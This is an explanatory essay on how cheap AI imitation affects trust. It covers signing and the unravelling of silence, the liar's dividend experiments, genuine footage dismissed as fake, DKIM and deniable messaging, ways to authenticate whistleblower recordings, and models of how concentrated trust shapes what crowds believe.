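In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied people who can prove something but don't have to. They showed that if proof takes no money or effort and everyone knows it is available, others can learn as much from silence as from speech.

Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, which ranges from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, and can show buyers a certificate of it for free. If buyers assume that uncertified goods are average, they pay 50 for them, so every seller with goods above 50 shows the certificate. Buyers then realise that the remaining goods average 25 and pay only that, so sellers with goods between 25 and 50 show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with the very worst goods have any reason to withhold the certificate. Economists call this process unravelling.

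Signing could spread in the same way. The most careful agencies would start signing their genuine announcements so that patients believe them. Unsigned announcements would then become more suspect, which would give other agencies a reason to sign. Poynter (2026), a journalism organisation, published a similar prediction that once provenance data is the norm for photographs and videos, "its absence will warn audiences to be skeptical".

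Unravelling stops early if some honest people can't provide proof. If one seller in five can't get a certificate, buyers will pay about 31 for uncertified goods, and sellers whose goods are worth less than that can hide among those who couldn't get one. Impostors could hide in the same way among small agencies that can't afford to sign.

The argument fails for words that a speaker never wished to publish. Suppose a technician at the medicines agency secretly records the head saying that a contaminated batch should stay on sale until after a budget hearing. The head won't sign the recording whether it is genuine or made with a cloned voice, so the missing signature is no evidence either way. Unlike a seller who can prove that a product is good, the head can't use a signature to prove that the recording is fake.

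A good record of signing notices might even help a dishonest agency head deny a genuine leak. Patients who have learned to reject unsigned notices may also reject an unsigned leak, although the agency never promised to sign private conversations.

Silence can be revealing again if the speaker has other evidence. An agency that records its own meetings could release the full recording, so a refusal would look suspicious. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted on Twitter that there might be tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) recounts that when Trump couldn't produce any, many observers took this as support for Comey's version.

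### Does crying "deepfake" work?

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in 2019. They argued that false denials become more believable as the public understands deepfakes better, so even a campaign to warn people about fakes can help liars. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this from a small experiment with 100 people. Those who had first watched clearly labelled AI videos were more doubtful about the genuine videos that followed.

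The main evidence on whether politicians gain from such denials is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). It reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, the first in February 2021 and the last two in November 2022. Participants learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it.

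In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the incident and others read a text version based on its transcript. The other three experiments used only text. Most participants then saw either no response from the politician or a claim, written by the researchers, that the story or video was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

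Both versions worked against text reports. Stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in a repeat. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people saying they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Claiming a report was fake also worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial. However, Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

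In 2021, neither stressing uncertainty nor blaming opponents helped politicians against video. In the 2022 repeat, stressing uncertainty still failed, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, and an election had just taken place, so either could explain the change. Some of the difference between text and video may also come from the wording. The politicians said only that the written story was false, but they called the video a deepfake, which implies that someone made an effort to fake it.

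Support rose even though belief in the scandal did not consistently fall. Some voters may like a politician who fights back, and proving that a recording is genuine wouldn't change their minds.

These experiments predate today's video generators, and a newer one suggests that video may no longer offer much protection against false denials. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, recruited in German in early 2024, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants imagined finding it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the clip a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they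 apologised. The false deepfake claim also made participants more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip.

But an apology confirms the accusation, and no group saw a politician who stayed silent, so crying deepfake may have seemed effective mainly because apologising was so damaging. In the researchers' analysis, doubts about the video explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Most participants were students, and few were likely to know the politicians, whereas about half of the videos used by Schiff and colleagues were somewhat familiar to participants.

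When people know the speaker, they may judge a recording mostly by loyalty. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a fake recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, that appeared on X in March 2024. People generally rejected it, but mostly because it conflicted with their politics. Distrust of the source made up 37% of the reasons the study counted, and support for the general another 15.1%. The same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording.

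### Genuine footage dismissed as AI

In May 2025, a video showed Brigitte Macron apparently pushing her husband, the French president, in the face as their plane's door opened in Vietnam. RTÉ's *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?* reports that a senior adviser first suggested to journalists that AI might have generated it. The president's office did not acknowledge that the footage was real until the Associated Press had published it in full. The adviser may not have been lying. The misinformation researcher Claire Wardle told RTÉ that the president's staff might have found the scene too unlikely to be real.

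That September, a clip showed someone throwing bags out of a White House window. The White House told several news outlets that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but within hours Trump called it "probably AI-generated", as Smith (2025) reports. He then said, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, "If something happens that’s really bad, maybe I’ll have to just blame AI."

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had the opposite problem in March 2026, when he wanted people to believe his videos. Rumours of his death spread during the war with Iran (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). When he gave a video press conference, social media users claimed that one frame showed six fingers on his hand. According to BOOM, X's own chatbot, Grok, then described the footage to users as AI-generated. Netanyahu filmed himself in a café, showing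 five fingers on each hand, but sceptics said that his coffee should have spilled. He later appeared beside the US ambassador in another video to say that he was alive.

A signature from his office would probably not have helped much, because the videos were already on his official account and the sceptics suspected the Israeli government itself of faking them. Better evidence came from people outside the government. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero found that its interior matched an older video by someone else. Detection software was less decisive. One company found no sign of AI in the café video, but two university researchers got mixed results.

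Members of the public also dismiss genuine footage without prompting by the people in it. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026, a video emerged of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers. Many commenters insisted it was AI-generated, according to Poynter. Even tools for correcting misinformation can spread this mistake. In September 2026, a community note (a correction written by users of X) cast doubt on a real clip of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the clip to an upload from summer 2025 and found that the media had covered his remarks.

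### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini worries more about what happens to honesty if recordings stop being convincing evidence than about any one denial. We learn much of what we know from what other people tell us, and Rini argues that recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop" that helps keep what they say reliable.

Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. In 2018, Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned. Today he could say that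 someone had cloned his voice, which would be much easier to believe.

Rini considers a less visible effect more important, which is that people who know they might have been recorded have a reason to tell the truth even if they weren't. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a recording of a meeting exists, and a 90% chance that the public would believe it. Lying about the meeting then carries an 18% risk of exposure. If the chance that the public would believe the recording drops to 30%, the risk falls to 6%, even if nobody ever fakes a recording of the official.

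In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote disagrees with Rini about where the authority of recordings came from. Rini compares watching a video to seeing an event for oneself, which doesn't require trust in anyone else. If deepfakes force viewers to trust whoever made a video, the video becomes one more person's word and can no longer serve as an independent check on what others say.

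Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always depended on other people. A thermometer reading is reliable only because people designed and maintained the instrument properly, even though reading it doesn't seem to involve trusting anyone. The reliability of recordings likewise depended on the norms of the people who made and published them. Habgood-Coote also suggests that society may not need an independent backstop, because people can check different witnesses' accounts against one another.

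This explains well why the Associated Press could settle the argument about the Macron video. It is less reassuring about secret recordings, which often come from people the public has never heard of. Even if Habgood-Coote is right about the past, an official deciding whether to lie will care how the public would react to such a recording now.

### Proof that outlasts the conversation

Some leaked messages have signatures because software added them automatically. Mail services need a DKIM signature only when a message arrives, but anyone who keeps the message and the public key can check the signature years later.

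In 2016, WikiLeaks published e-mails stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Some Democrats suggested that the collection might include doctored messages, but security researchers found valid DKIM signatures on some of the disputed ones. In 2022, *The Washington Post* asked two experts to examine about 129,000 e-mails on a drive said to hold data from Hunter Biden's laptop. One verified nearly 22,000, mainly through DKIM signatures, and the other verified far fewer. The e-mails they couldn't verify weren't necessarily fake, since many genuine e-mails have no signature that anyone can still check.

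Such proof helps journalists, but it also makes stolen messages more valuable to thieves and blackmailers. The cryptographer Matthew Green therefore proposed in 2020 that mail providers change their DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old e-mail, so a valid signature would no longer prove that a stolen message was genuine. Spam filters would still work because they check signatures when messages arrive, before the key is published.

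Some messaging systems let recipients verify who wrote a message without giving them proof they could show to others. Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer introduced Off-the-Record Messaging in 2004, and Signal uses a similar approach. Suppose the head of an agency messages a deputy. Their phones agree on a shared secret key. The head's phone uses the key to calculate a short tag for each message, and the deputy's phone uses it to check the tag. The deputy knows that the head wrote the message, because only the two of them have the key and the deputy didn't write it. But the deputy can't prove this to a reporter, because the deputy could have invented the message and calculated its tag. An ordinary digital signature would let the reporter check that the message came from the head, because only the head could have produced that signature.

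In practice, this deniability helps only someone who is willing to deny the messages and is more believable than the other people in the conversation. The deputy can still show the phone to a reporter or testify about the conversation, and many people will believe a screenshot without asking about cryptography. When *The Atlantic* revealed messages about military strikes from a Signal chat that included Rubio, a White House spokesman said they appeared to be authentic.

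Private speech deserves some protection of this kind, because staff need to be able to test a bad idea or complain about a minister without giving permanent proof to anyone who later steals a phone. But a decision to leave contaminated tablets on sale affects the public, so officials shouldn't be able to make it in a chat they can later disown. It would be reasonable to require the agency to sign and archive its decisions on recalls, including decisions not to recall, and leave ordinary conversation deniable. Officials could still keep their real reasons out of the archive, and the public may then have to rely on someone who secretly recorded them.

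### Who can vouch for a whistleblower's recording?

The technician who recorded the head can't get the head's signature, and signing in their own name would reveal who made the recording. A phone that signs what it records creates a similar danger. Poynter warns that the phone's serial number could identify a whistleblower.

It would be safer for the technician to have a time-stamping service sign only the file's hash on the day of the meeting, through an account that doesn't identify them. The hash reveals nothing about the recording, but the signed hash can later show that the recording existed that day. A forger can time-stamp a voice clone too, but can only include what they know at the time. If the head mentions a contaminated batch that the agency didn't make public until a week later, a forger would at least have needed inside information.

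Investigators can also examine the sound. In March 2025, an unknown person leaked audio of a phone call from July 2024 in which Sheikh Hasina, then prime minister of Bangladesh, seemed to authorise deadly force against protesters. The BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests* reports that Bangladeshi police matched the voice to known recordings of Hasina. The match was weak evidence on its own because a good clone might also match, and because the police by then answered to the government that had replaced Hasina's.

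The BBC therefore gave the recording to Earshot, a group of audio forensics experts. They found no evidence of editing and considered it highly unlikely that software had generated the speech. They also detected the faint hum of mains electricity, and background sounds suggesting that someone had played the call through a speaker in a room. The hum's frequency varies slightly over time, so a cut can leave a visible break in the pattern. But a forger could get an unbroken hum by playing a cloned call aloud and recording it, so the hum alone can't prove that a recording is genuine.

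Hasina's party disputed what the recording meant, saying it did not "reflect any illegal intentions", according to the journalism network GIJN. A tribunal in Bangladesh has since sentenced Hasina over the killings.

*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) argues that courts may cope even if fakes become impossible to detect. Witnesses have always been able to lie and photographers to stage pictures, so courts rely on each side to challenge the other's evidence and ask whether it fits the surrounding facts, rather than on spotting forgeries by eye. But the public has to judge the recording, often within hours, without a court's power to order the head to hand over a phone and diary or to punish witnesses who lie.

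A newsroom's reporters can do part of this work by meeting the technician, inspecting the original file, finding other people who attended the meeting and asking the head to respond. Suppose an editor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the recording is genuine. If a forensic result is three times as likely for a genuine recording as for a fake, and a second witness's account is five times as likely, the chance rises to 79%, but only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the technician supplied both the file and the witness, a single plot could explain both, and the editor should be much less confident.

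The newspaper can then publish the recording under its own signature, as Jacobs proposed for protecting sources. The signature helps only readers who trust the newspaper. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) similarly argues that provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions behind them. If the government controls the country's main newsrooms, the technician may have a genuine recording but find no one who is both willing to check it and able to convince the public.

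## Does cheap imitation concentrate trust in a few voices, and when is that dangerous?

Readers who can't judge the technician's recording have to decide whether to believe the newspaper that published it. As fakes become more common, readers may face that choice more often and come to rely on a few names they already trust. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly relied more on applicants' work histories once they could learn little from well-written proposals.

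Schellmann and colleagues describe two possible futures for news, which could also coexist. In one, people lose confidence in facts altogether. In the other, they still trust a smaller set of producers and are suspicious of everything else. Those producers would probably be large, because checking takes specialist staff, tools and databases that mainly the best-funded organisations can afford.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

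The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17,199 readers took a short quiz in February and March 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which pictures were AI-generated. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries they came from.

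Readers got only 28% of the AI questions right, while guessing at random among the four answers would have given 25%. They got 88% right in the geography quiz.

Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, and reported slightly less trust in all six news outlets and platforms the researchers asked about, including SZ. But over the next three days they visited SZ's pages 2.5% more often than the comparison group, and five months later the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher. Since few subscribers cancel in any five months, this meant about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention is worth €456,000 a year, which gives a newspaper a commercial reason to remind readers how convincing fakes are.

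Campante, Durante and colleagues put the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations in an earlier working paper with the same title (2025) and at 0.05 in their 2026 slides. The two figures may measure different things. In the slides' detailed results, trust in each outlet or platform fell by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, and an index combining all six fell by about 0.09. The change was small either way, with trust in SZ falling by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3.

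These readers were not typical of the public, since 94% already subscribed to the newspaper. The extra visits came from heavy readers, who were already visiting about 11 times a day, while light readers didn't change their habits. The trial's registration, Campante's *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), left open which kind of reader would respond more, so the researchers found this pattern in the data rather than predicting it.

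The immediate effects also seem to have faded. After the first five days, the difference in visits was no longer statistically clear. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different, smaller sample of 1,683 people and found that the quiz had no effect on concern about misinformation. This doesn't contradict the subscription result, because someone who decides not to cancel in April may stay subscribed.

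The experiment can't show whether trust became more concentrated. The researchers could track about 6,000 of the quiz takers, and only on SZ's own pages, so they don't know whether these readers abandoned other sources or just read more news. Reminders about fakes can also make people more doubtful without directing them to any particular source. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports that information about generative AI made people less inclined to believe news.

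A second trial with the newspaper was much larger. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), the researchers planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups in September 2025. One would receive an article and quiz about spotting deepfake videos, another a link to an unrelated story, and the third no e-mail. Neither the registry entry nor the slides from July 2026 give any results. Because everyone in that trial was also a subscriber, even a clear result would be weak evidence about people who don't already trust a newspaper.

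### Why people might return to a source they trust less

Campante and colleagues explain their findings with a simple economic model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet's reports contain some error. AI-generated fakes add error to every outlet's reports, but they add less when the outlet checks its material carefully.

Suppose a newspaper's reports have an error of 1 and a free website's have an error of 2 (the numbers are invented). Fakes add 2 to the error of any outlet that doesn't check for them. The website doesn't check, so its error rises to 4. The newspaper's checks remove three-quarters of the added error, so its error rises only to 1.5. A reader is right to trust both less than before, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to 2.5, so the reader has more reason to pay for the newspaper.

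In an extended version of the model, outlets set their own prices. The trustworthy ones charge more and still sell more, while the others have to cut their prices. Economists call this market power, the ability to raise prices without losing most customers. Outlets that were already good also invest more in checking, which widens the gap.

The model depends on the newspaper being able to catch fakes. If it caught none, its error would rise to 3, and readers would have less reason to pay for it than before. The model also depends on readers knowing which outlets check well. The quiz didn't improve SZ's checking, so any effect it had on readers' behaviour came from their beliefs about the newspaper. An outlet with a good reputation and poor checking could benefit in the same way, at least until somebody exposed a serious mistake.

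### Where people turn when they are in doubt

Surveys give a broader picture than data on one newspaper's subscribers, although people may not do what they say they would. Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025) describes an international survey that asked people how they would check important online news they suspected was false. The most common answer was a news source they trusted (38%), followed by official sources such as government websites (35%) and search engines (33%).

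The survey doesn't suggest that the public as a whole is retreating to a few newspapers. In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, 62% did not name a trusted news source. Even if you include people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or social media, only 43% would rely on publishers. People under 35 were about as likely as older people to name trusted news, but were more likely to also mention other users' comments, social media and AI chatbots.

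The medicines agency can take encouragement from how many people would check an official website, where they could find its signed notices. But people with little formal education were much less likely to name official sources or news outlets. About a fifth of respondents couldn't say where they stood politically, and 29% of that group didn't know where they would check. An agency that expects patients to look up its warnings will miss many of these people.

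The concentration of trust also varies by country. When the researchers asked for specific names, the BBC came far ahead of any other in the UK, as did the public broadcaster DR in Denmark. In the United States the top two were CNN and Fox News, which mostly appeal to opposite political camps. Each can expose the other's mistakes, but a correction on CNN does little for someone who believes only Fox, and vice versa. Two leading sources may therefore be little safer than one, since each camp may in practice have one dominant voice.

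Some audiences are moving away from news organisations. Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) reports that 27% of people across 48 countries and territories get information each week from news creators, individuals or small groups who publish mainly on social media and video sites. Most of these people also use other news. In the United States, 15% said creators met all or most of their news needs, but only 3% used nothing else. People who rely most on creators tend to see them as more trustworthy than traditional media, though the public as a whole often sees them as less trustworthy.

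These shifts don't necessarily spread trust more widely. In France, Hugo Travers, who publishes as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28% of people under 35, twice the share reached by the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper *Le Figaro*. Schellmann and colleagues similarly argue that trust in institutions still works but that its beneficiaries have changed. They also suggest that newsrooms could learn from creators, who often explain how they know something and answer their critics in public.

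General trust in news remains low. GIJN summarises a 2026 survey in which 37% of people said they trusted news overall, compared with 32% for news from search engines, 22% for news on social media and 20% for news in AI answers. People seem to distinguish between more and less reliable ways of getting news, but these figures are at least as consistent with a public that is suspicious of nearly everything as with one that trusts a few voices.

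The evidence for concentration is mixed. Loyal readers of a respected newspaper drew slightly closer to it when they saw how good fakes were, and many people have one or two names they would check first. We don't yet know whether cheap imitation will push the rest of the public the same way.

### The power to make others believed

A source that many people rely on has epistemic power. *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power*, by Archer, Cawston and colleagues, defines this as the extent to which a person can influence what others think, believe and know, and can help other people gain such influence or prevent them from having it. A teacher explaining algebra to a class influences what the pupils know. When the teacher praises one pupil's mathematics, that pupil gains influence too, because the others will take the pupil's answers more seriously.

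The head of the medicines agency also has both abilities. They can persuade patients that a batch is contaminated, and they can make an unknown toxicologist credible by recommending their work or discredit a critic by calling the critic's evidence fake.

Epistemic power can come from being credible. This becomes a problem when people consider someone more credible than they are, which Archer and colleagues call a credibility excess. They give the example of a leading chemistry professor who makes public statements about treating cancer. Celebrities can also greatly influence medical decisions. In 2013 Angelina Jolie wrote about having a mastectomy after learning she had a high risk of breast cancer, and urged other women to find out their own risk. In the next 15 days, the number of American women taking the same genetic test rose by 64%. The advice may have been good for many of them, but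 Jolie's fame gave it an influence that expertise alone would not have given it.

Attention is a source of power separate from credibility. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, got a major newspaper to publish his manifesto by threatening to continue his bombings. This probably didn't make him more credible, but it let his ideas reach people who might find them appealing. Attention can also pass from one person to another. In December 2025, the American YouTuber Nick Shirley published a video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. According to the Reuters Institute, Vice President JD Vance amplified the video, which had more than 100 million views and led to federal investigations despite limited evidence.

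Authentication protects a speaker's credibility from impostors, but it doesn't make the speaker deserve that credibility. Speakers who sign their statements may even gain power without becoming better informed, because people have become more suspicious of everyone who doesn't.

Philosophers disagree about how much concentrated trust threatens democracy. Archer and colleagues argue that unchecked epistemic power undermines the legitimacy of existing democracies. *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism* (Archer and Cawston, 2021) argues that celebrities' epistemic power can support elite theories of democracy, which give leaders a larger role than ordinary citizens, but that it also creates risks to which these theories are especially vulnerable.

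### How one voice comes to dominate a crowd

Whether such influence makes people's beliefs less accurate depends partly on what they would have believed without it. A large crowd can be surprisingly accurate when its members make different mistakes, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when this survives conversation. In their model, everyone starts with an estimate of some quantity, such as how common a side effect is. Each estimate equals the truth plus a random error, and the errors are independent. People then talk repeatedly, each time replacing their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to. If *T* is the table of these weights and *p*(*t*) is the list of everyone's estimates after *t* rounds, then

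*p*(*t*) = *T* *p*(*t* − 1).

The crowd ends up agreeing as long as everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and the estimates don't keep cycling. The final estimate is a weighted average of the original ones, and each person's weight measures their influence.

A little attention can produce a lot of influence. Suppose the public gives an official 3% of its attention and divides the other 97% equally among its own members. The official keeps 93% of the weight on their own estimate and gives the public 7%. If *s* is the official's influence, it must satisfy

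*s* = 0.93*s* + 0.03(1 − *s*),

so *s* is 0.3. The official's first estimate makes up 30% of what everyone finally believes, however large the public is. If the official instead gave the public 97% of the weight, their influence would be only 3%. The official dominates the crowd mostly by not listening to it.

Golub and Jackson prove that a growing crowd converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. The crowd fails when a small group keeps a lasting share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. For example, a patient who never hears the official may still follow a neighbour who does. Crowds can also fail when small groups give too little attention to everyone else, so splitting the public into closed circles would not solve the problem. How quickly people reach agreement is unrelated to whether they are right.

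The cost of concentration is easy to calculate. Take the typical error of one person as 1. If 1,000 people make independent errors and have equal influence, the typical error of their average is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. If one of them has 30% of the influence and the rest share the remainder equally, it is

√(0.3² + 0.7²/999) ≈ 0.30,

almost ten times as large. The other 999 people barely help, because they can't cancel out the leader's mistake.

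This assumes that the leader is no better informed than anyone else. If the leader's typical error is a tenth of other people's, the crowd's error falls from 0.30 to about 0.04, which is still slightly worse than if everyone had equal influence. The best weight for a leader this accurate would be about 9%. For 30% to be the best weight, the leader would have to be about 21 times as accurate as everyone else.

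The calculation changes if the crowd's members share a mistake. Suppose they have all heard the same rumour, so that the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.1. As the crowd grows, the typical error of its average levels off at about 0.32 times that of a single member. An independent expert who is ten times as accurate as one member should now get about 91% of the weight, which reduces the combined error to about 0.10 times a single member's. Whether to follow a few voices therefore depends on how independent everyone else is, and people who get their news from the same few feeds may be less independent than they seem.

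Many people also start with no information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to include them and shows that in some networks, for most small sets of informed people, the final belief reflects only what one of them knew. The researchers call this a "belief dictatorship". It would not occur in the same networks if everyone started with some evidence of their own.

In Golub and Jackson's deliberately crude model, people never change how much they listen to each other, whereas real patients can stop listening to an official who was wrong last year. They note that in a related model with more rational people, a small group can mislead everyone only if it provides all the information that a huge number of others receive. In their own model, the group needs only some attention from everybody.

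### What happens when people can see results

People often learn from other people's results as well as their words. In 1998, the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal showed that a few prominent people can mislead a society even when others can see their results. Suppose farmers can grow a familiar crop with a known yield or a new one that is better on average but varies from year to year. Each farmer sees the neighbours' harvests and those of the same few famous farms, which Bala and Goyal call the royal family. If the famous farms have several bad years with the new crop, farmers everywhere may give up on it, and then they can't discover that it was better. If farmers had watched only their neighbours, bad luck in one district would not have put off farmers in the others.

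Stubborn people can prevent this. If one farmer is confident enough to keep growing the new crop, the neighbours eventually see the good harvests and plant it too. Golub and Jackson explain that stubbornness doesn't have this benefit when people only exchange opinions, because no new evidence arrives.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola placed 1,360 people in groups of 40 to test how networks affect estimates. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal, and earned more for better answers. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of the same central person. A third set of groups saw nobody else's answers.

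When nobody was central, discussion made the groups' average estimates more accurate, even though people's answers became more alike. Those who had started close to the truth tended to revise less, so they pulled the others towards them. Groups with a central person moved towards that person's answer, which helped if the answer lay in the direction of the truth and made the group less accurate if it didn't. Errors were more likely to grow in these groups than in those without a central person.

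The researchers chose the central person without regard to skill, so their experiment tested the effect of prominence, not expertise. Still, it shows that people can learn from each other without losing the benefits of a crowd, provided nobody gets attention out of proportion to what they know.

David Estlund made a related argument about voting in 1994. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result, if voters decide a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. Estlund showed that opinion leaders don't always destroy this independence, though many writers had assumed they must. Under certain conditions, deferring to a leader can make each voter more accurate while leaving their votes independent, which makes the majority more accurate too.

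Copying a leader indiscriminately can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose 101 doctors vote independently on whether a drug is causing a side effect, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose each doctor tosses a coin, copies a famous professor on heads, and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the professor is right 80% of the time, each doctor's accuracy rises to 70%. But when the professor is wrong, only about 30% of the doctors vote correctly, so the majority is almost certainly wrong too. The group's accuracy falls to about 80%.

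No doctor has done anything foolish, so the group can't rely on its members to notice the problem. In a very large group, the majority would remain reliable if each doctor copied the professor less than a sixth of the time, because more than half would still be right when the professor was wrong.

### The case for relying on a few experts

The models and experiments above are about questions on which many people each know a little. Whether a batch of tablets is contaminated is a different kind of question, because the agency's laboratory has tested the tablets and patients haven't. Averaging a million patients' guesses would add little information. Side effects are closer to the crowd models, since thousands of patients each have some experience of their own. An agency can reasonably ask people to trust its laboratory on contamination while it listens to them about symptoms.

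In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on experts is often rational. A layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even without being able to understand those reasons. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have fewer well-founded beliefs and more crude, untested ones. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

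This leaves patients to choose whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman discussed five kinds of evidence laypeople can use. They can listen to how competing experts argue, see how many other experts agree, look at credentials and other experts' assessments, consider whether anyone has a stake in the answer, and check who has been right before.

Goldman warned against simply counting supporters. If an independent pharmacologist is right 80% of the time, they are four times as likely to agree with the agency when it is right as when it is wrong, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. A follower who repeats whatever the agency announces would agree in either case, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence, no matter how many such followers there are.

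Easy imitation makes several of these clues less reliable. An impostor can attribute predictions to an expert who never made them, invent colleagues who agree, or claim someone else's credentials. Authentication therefore helps even people who want to rely on experts critically, because they can't judge an expert's record without knowing which statements belong in it. It also lets them discover that ten apparently separate endorsements came from one press office.

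The argument for relying on experts supports trusting a few people on a particular question, as long as outsiders can check how well they do. It doesn't justify trusting the same people on everything or ignoring those who disagree with them. A patient may reasonably believe the agency about a batch of tablets but doubt its account of its own budget.

### One mistake that reaches everyone

Even a competent and honest source sometimes makes mistakes, and everyone who relies on it is misled together. Suppose the agency's laboratory wrongly reports contamination in one clean batch in 100. If each of ten regions had its own laboratory with the same error rate, the average patient would receive a false warning just as often. But if all ten tested the same batch, the other nine would usually contradict the one that was wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that a majority would wrongly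 report contamination in a clean batch is about two in ten billion.

When only one laboratory tests a batch of tablets, patients have no conflicting result to alert them if the agency's warning is wrong. They all throw away their tablets at once, which could also cause a shortage. A signature doesn't reduce this risk, because the agency really did issue the warning.

Adding sources helps only if they can fail separately. If all ten laboratories use the same test kit, and it gives a false result for one clean batch in 1,000, a shared mistake is about five million times as likely as it was without the faulty kit. Likewise, if ten newsrooms sign one news agency's story, their signatures don't show that all ten checked it.

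A few independent checks are worth keeping even when one source is clearly the best. Most patients can follow the agency as long as some university laboratories and hospital pharmacists keep testing tablets themselves and can publish what they find. Their results can also help the agency correct a mistake before it harms many people.

### A trusted speaker who deceives people

A trusted speaker may also mislead people deliberately. Suppose the head of the agency would gain 100 by hiding that staff ignored an early warning, but would lose 400 in reputation if the public learned the truth. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected loss is 200, which is more than the gain. But a head with enough epistemic power may be able to persuade the public that a journalist's evidence is fake. If this reduces the chance to 20%, the expected loss falls to 80, and the head is better off lying.

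Greater trust also gives the head more to lose, which discourages lying. If the loss from exposure rose from 400 to 600, a 20% chance of being caught would again deter the lie. Concentrated trust therefore doesn't automatically make speakers less honest. It becomes dangerous when the speaker's ability to discredit critics grows faster than the penalty for being caught, or when nobody else has enough of an audience to expose a lie.

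A trusted speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. Archer and colleagues describe agenda-setting research, which finds that people judge an issue's importance by how much attention the media give it. An agency could publish accurate, signed notices about small problems every day and leave out the one that would embarrass a minister. Patients who checked every signature would still have a distorted picture. To find the omission, they would need another source with different interests.

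Independent creators have sometimes provided an alternative where governments dominate the media. The Reuters Institute cites a Reporters Without Borders estimate that the Turkish government controls around 90% of the national media. Many people there have turned to the few remaining independent outlets and to news creators, some of them journalists who can no longer work freely in mainstream media. The five creators people in Turkey named most often all criticize the government. In Hungary, Péter Magyar used a strong social media following to help defeat Viktor Orbán, whose government had dominated the mainstream media.

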